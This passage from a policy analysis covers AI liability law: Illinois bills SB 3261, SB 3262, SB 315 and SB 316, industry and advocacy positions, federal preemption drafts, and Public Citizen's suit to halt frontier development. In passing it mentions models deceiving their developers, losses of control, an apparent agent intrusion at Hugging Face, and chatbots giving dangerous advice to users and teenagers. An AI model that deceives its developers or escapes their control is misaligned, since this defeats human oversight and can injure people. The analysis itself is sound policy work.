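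Illinois's SB 3261 could have helped some plaintiffs indirectly. In Illinois, violating a safety statute is prima facie evidence of negligence, so the defendant must respond with evidence that it acted reasonably. The Illinois Supreme Court confirmed this in *Kalata v. Anheuser-Busch* (1991). SB 3261 would have barred large frontier developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and victims of a catastrophe could have cited that ban. The bill had no matching ban for risks to children, so a family would have had to show that the provider broke a plan the provider itself had written and published.

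The definitions also left a gap, because a "child safety risk" had to come from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot the developer itself operated. Character.AI might have earned enough to count as a large chatbot provider, but if its owner had never trained a frontier model, the risks its characters posed to teenagers would not have counted as child safety risks.

The real liability provisions were in SB 3262, the Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026). It would have allowed product defect claims for physical or financial injury from a foreseeable harmful output caused by negligent or defective design, training or architecture. That would have settled whether companion apps are products or services for liability purposes. Users could also have sued over a missing crisis protocol for the greater of their actual losses or $5,000 per violation.

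Under SB 3262, courts would have presumed that any app that drew on a user's past conversations was a companion product. If the hardware chain's chatbot remembered Ellis's earlier questions, he might have been able to sue under the bill over the advice about bleach. The chain could have argued in response that users don't form relationships with a drain-cleaning assistant.

SB 3261 attracted support from both camps and both parties. Anthropic backed it and its companion bill in the Illinois House. The seven co-sponsors who joined in February included Sue Rezin, a Republican, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Rezin had her own bill to make companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information caused physical or financial harm. Cutinello reported that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project argued for regulation at an April hearing, citing both the families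 suing over children's suicides and developers' findings that their models might help novices build biological weapons.

SB 3261 still did not get a vote. In May, Edly-Allen switched her support to a negotiated bill, SB 315, which left out the provisions on children. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that she attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. Statehouse sources told Moore that the industry wanted Illinois to match California and New York, whose frontier laws do not cover child safety. That is a plausible reason for dropping the provisions, but Moore does not identify whose red lines they were, and Anthropic's support for the broader bill suggests that developers did not all want the same thing.

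### What SB 315 did with lawsuits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, after it passed the Senate 52–5 and the House unanimously. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the act's safety rules, and the act states that it creates no private right of action. It also preserves every right and remedy under existing law, so a family could still sue a developer for negligence after a catastrophe.

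Legislators clarified in a set of May amendments that the act created no civil liability. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say who requested the liability clarification. Secure AI supported the resulting law, so at least one safety organization accepted a frontier AI law without private suits. Its support does not show that it opposed such suits or that child-safety groups objected to the compromise.

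| Bill | Duty concerning catastrophic risk | Maximum penalty for a first violation | New right for injured people to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as passed | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, plus damages | No |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan | $1 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | No release at unreasonable risk | $10 million | No |
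| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety plan | $1 million | No |
| Illinois SB 3261 | No use or release at unreasonable risk | $1 million | Not addressed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety plan, with yearly audits | $1 million | No |

The audits could nevertheless produce evidence for lawsuits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and publish the audit report with redactions. An injured person could use a finding that the developer had ignored its own safety plan. However, the act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, so victims would have to ask a court to order their disclosure.

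SB 315 also requires fewer reports of near misses than SB 3261, which would have covered some losses of control that hurt nobody. Under SB 315, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer are also reportable. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, could therefore go unreported in Illinois. That would seriously hinder Weil's plan to make developers pay for near misses.

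Wisor also told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a developer could follow its safety plan and satisfy the auditor even if its model was still too risky to release. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the plan, not whether the plan is good enough. Wisor called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outsiders to judge the risk itself.

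### The fight over the chatbot bill

SB 316, another part of the same package, covers children's use of chatbots, and private suits became the main dispute over it. The bill would let people sue for actual damages under the state's consumer fraud law and would preserve product liability claims. In late May it was before a House committee. In *Comments on Illinois SB 316* (2026), CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, asked legislators to remove the private right of action and leave enforcement to the attorney general. It argued that lawsuits in such a technical and fast-changing area would discourage companies from offering new products.

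The trade association NetChoice went further in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026). It called the preservation of product liability "among the most problematic provisions" and predicted unlimited liability for behavior that no developer could foresee. It also argued that companies that invested in safety would face the same liability as those that did nothing. Neither complaint fits the clause very well. The clause preserves claims that people can already bring, so deleting it would not by itself abolish them. A company that makes its chatbot safer should also injure fewer people and lose fewer cases, even if it gets no formal credit. NetChoice's concern about conflicting enforcement is stronger, since local prosecutors across Illinois could each interpret the bill differently.

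Other industry groups have objected to liability on free-speech grounds. At the April hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association opposed a bill that would define AI as a product, arguing that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. Character Technologies made a similar argument in *Garcia*. A deputy attorney general did not share the industry's concerns. When the House considered a Chatbot Provider Liability Act, she testified that her office had seen real harm from false information, according to Vandalia Radio.

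Objections to SB 315 were mostly about cost and audits. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) called the audit requirement an impossible obligation on an unrealistic timeline. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition, told legislators that startups would have to spend scarce money on lawyers. The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so few startups will need one soon. Kudon had a better point about startups that build on open models, because the original training counts toward whether an adapted model is a frontier model under the law. Such a startup might have to publish a transparency report, though not pay for an audit.

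### Groups that work on both problems

The Transparency Coalition supports both disclosure requirements and liability. Its adviser Steve Wimmer praised SB 315 for replacing "blind trust with verifiable disclosure", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. He also backed SB 3502, a bill on unsafe AI design, because it would establish "real legal consequences" for companies whose products cause financial, physical or emotional harm. The table compares the coalition's record with those of three other organizations.

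| Organization | Frontier safety laws | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Coalition | Supported SB 315 | Supported legal consequences for unsafe design |
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53, SB 3261 and SB 315 | Asked for liability after catastrophes in 2024; opposed immunity in Illinois in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; supported SB 315 | Testified for the Illinois immunity bill, then disavowed its safe harbor |
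| NetChoice | Opposed SB 315 | Opposed private suits and preserved product liability claims in SB 316 |

Plaintiffs' lawyers have a direct interest in preserving lawsuits, and their trade group, the American Association for Justice, endorsed the federal AI LEAD Act. But a group that did not testify on a frontier bill may have been busy with another bill, so its absence is poor evidence of disagreement.

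The two constituencies joined forces most visibly in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. More than a hundred organizations, including labor and civil rights groups and Mothers Against Media Addiction, signed a letter opposing it. They warned that under the moratorium a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and not be held accountable. Encode also campaigned against it. The groups could all want states to remain free to adopt a liability rule without agreeing on which one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

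### What federal drafts would do to the right to sue

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the act would displace, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and laws about what happens once a company has released a model. Trahan told Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the cases against Meta and OpenAI could proceed.

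The line between development and release would matter most for new statutes. A state could probably still make developers strictly liable for harm from a released chatbot. But if it created a special claim for harm from agents that a developer runs internally, the developer could argue that the state was regulating development. A company like Hugging Face would still have an ordinary negligence claim, though negligence law limits recovery for economic loss.

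Courts can block a lawsuit even when federal law contains a clause preserving such suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her 1987 Honda should have had an airbag. Federal law preserved common-law liability, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. The Supreme Court held that her suit conflicted with the regulators' decision and blocked it. An AI developer could try the same argument if federal officials approved a range of safeguards and a plaintiff insisted on one of them. The argument would be weaker if the officials had set only minimum standards, as Trahan's office describes.

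The draft would also correct two weaknesses in SB 315. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), licensed outside organizations would judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, and developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The frontier audit and transparency requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, scrutinized its effect on state laws. ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House.

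Anthropic's draft AI safety bill became public in October. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic admitted the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

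The new wording could determine whether victims keep their claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during surgery. Federal law barred states from imposing "requirements" that differed from federal ones on approved medical devices. The Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict in a negligence or strict liability case could impose such a requirement, so the patient's claims failed. If Anthropic's draft displaced state "requirements" about catastrophic risk without an exception for lawsuits, developers could argue that it displaced negligence claims too. A clause like the one in the Great American AI Act would make that argument much harder.

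### Public Citizen's suit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Consumers more often use these laws against misleading prices or advertising.

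California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction or the return of money, but not damages, so the suit would not compensate anyone for an injury. However, an injunction avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a company that could never pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe can still obey an order to stop. The nonprofits can also sue before a catastrophe happens.

They do have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it isn't merely preparing a lawsuit. Public Citizen could cite its work on AI if it can connect that work to these five developers.

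Proving that frontier development is "unfair" will be harder. California courts have used several tests, one of which weighs the harm from a business practice against its usefulness. A judge would have to compare an uncertain chance of disaster with the benefits of future models, much as a jury would under the Hand formula, but with a whole industry's work at stake. The developers could reply that SB 53 regulates frontier models rather than banning them. That argument would defeat the claim under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) only if the legislature had clearly permitted the conduct or barred the suit, and a law requiring safety plans may do neither. Judges can also refuse to use the unfair competition law to settle complex questions of economic policy. Even a successful suit would bind only the defendants, so their competitors could continue.
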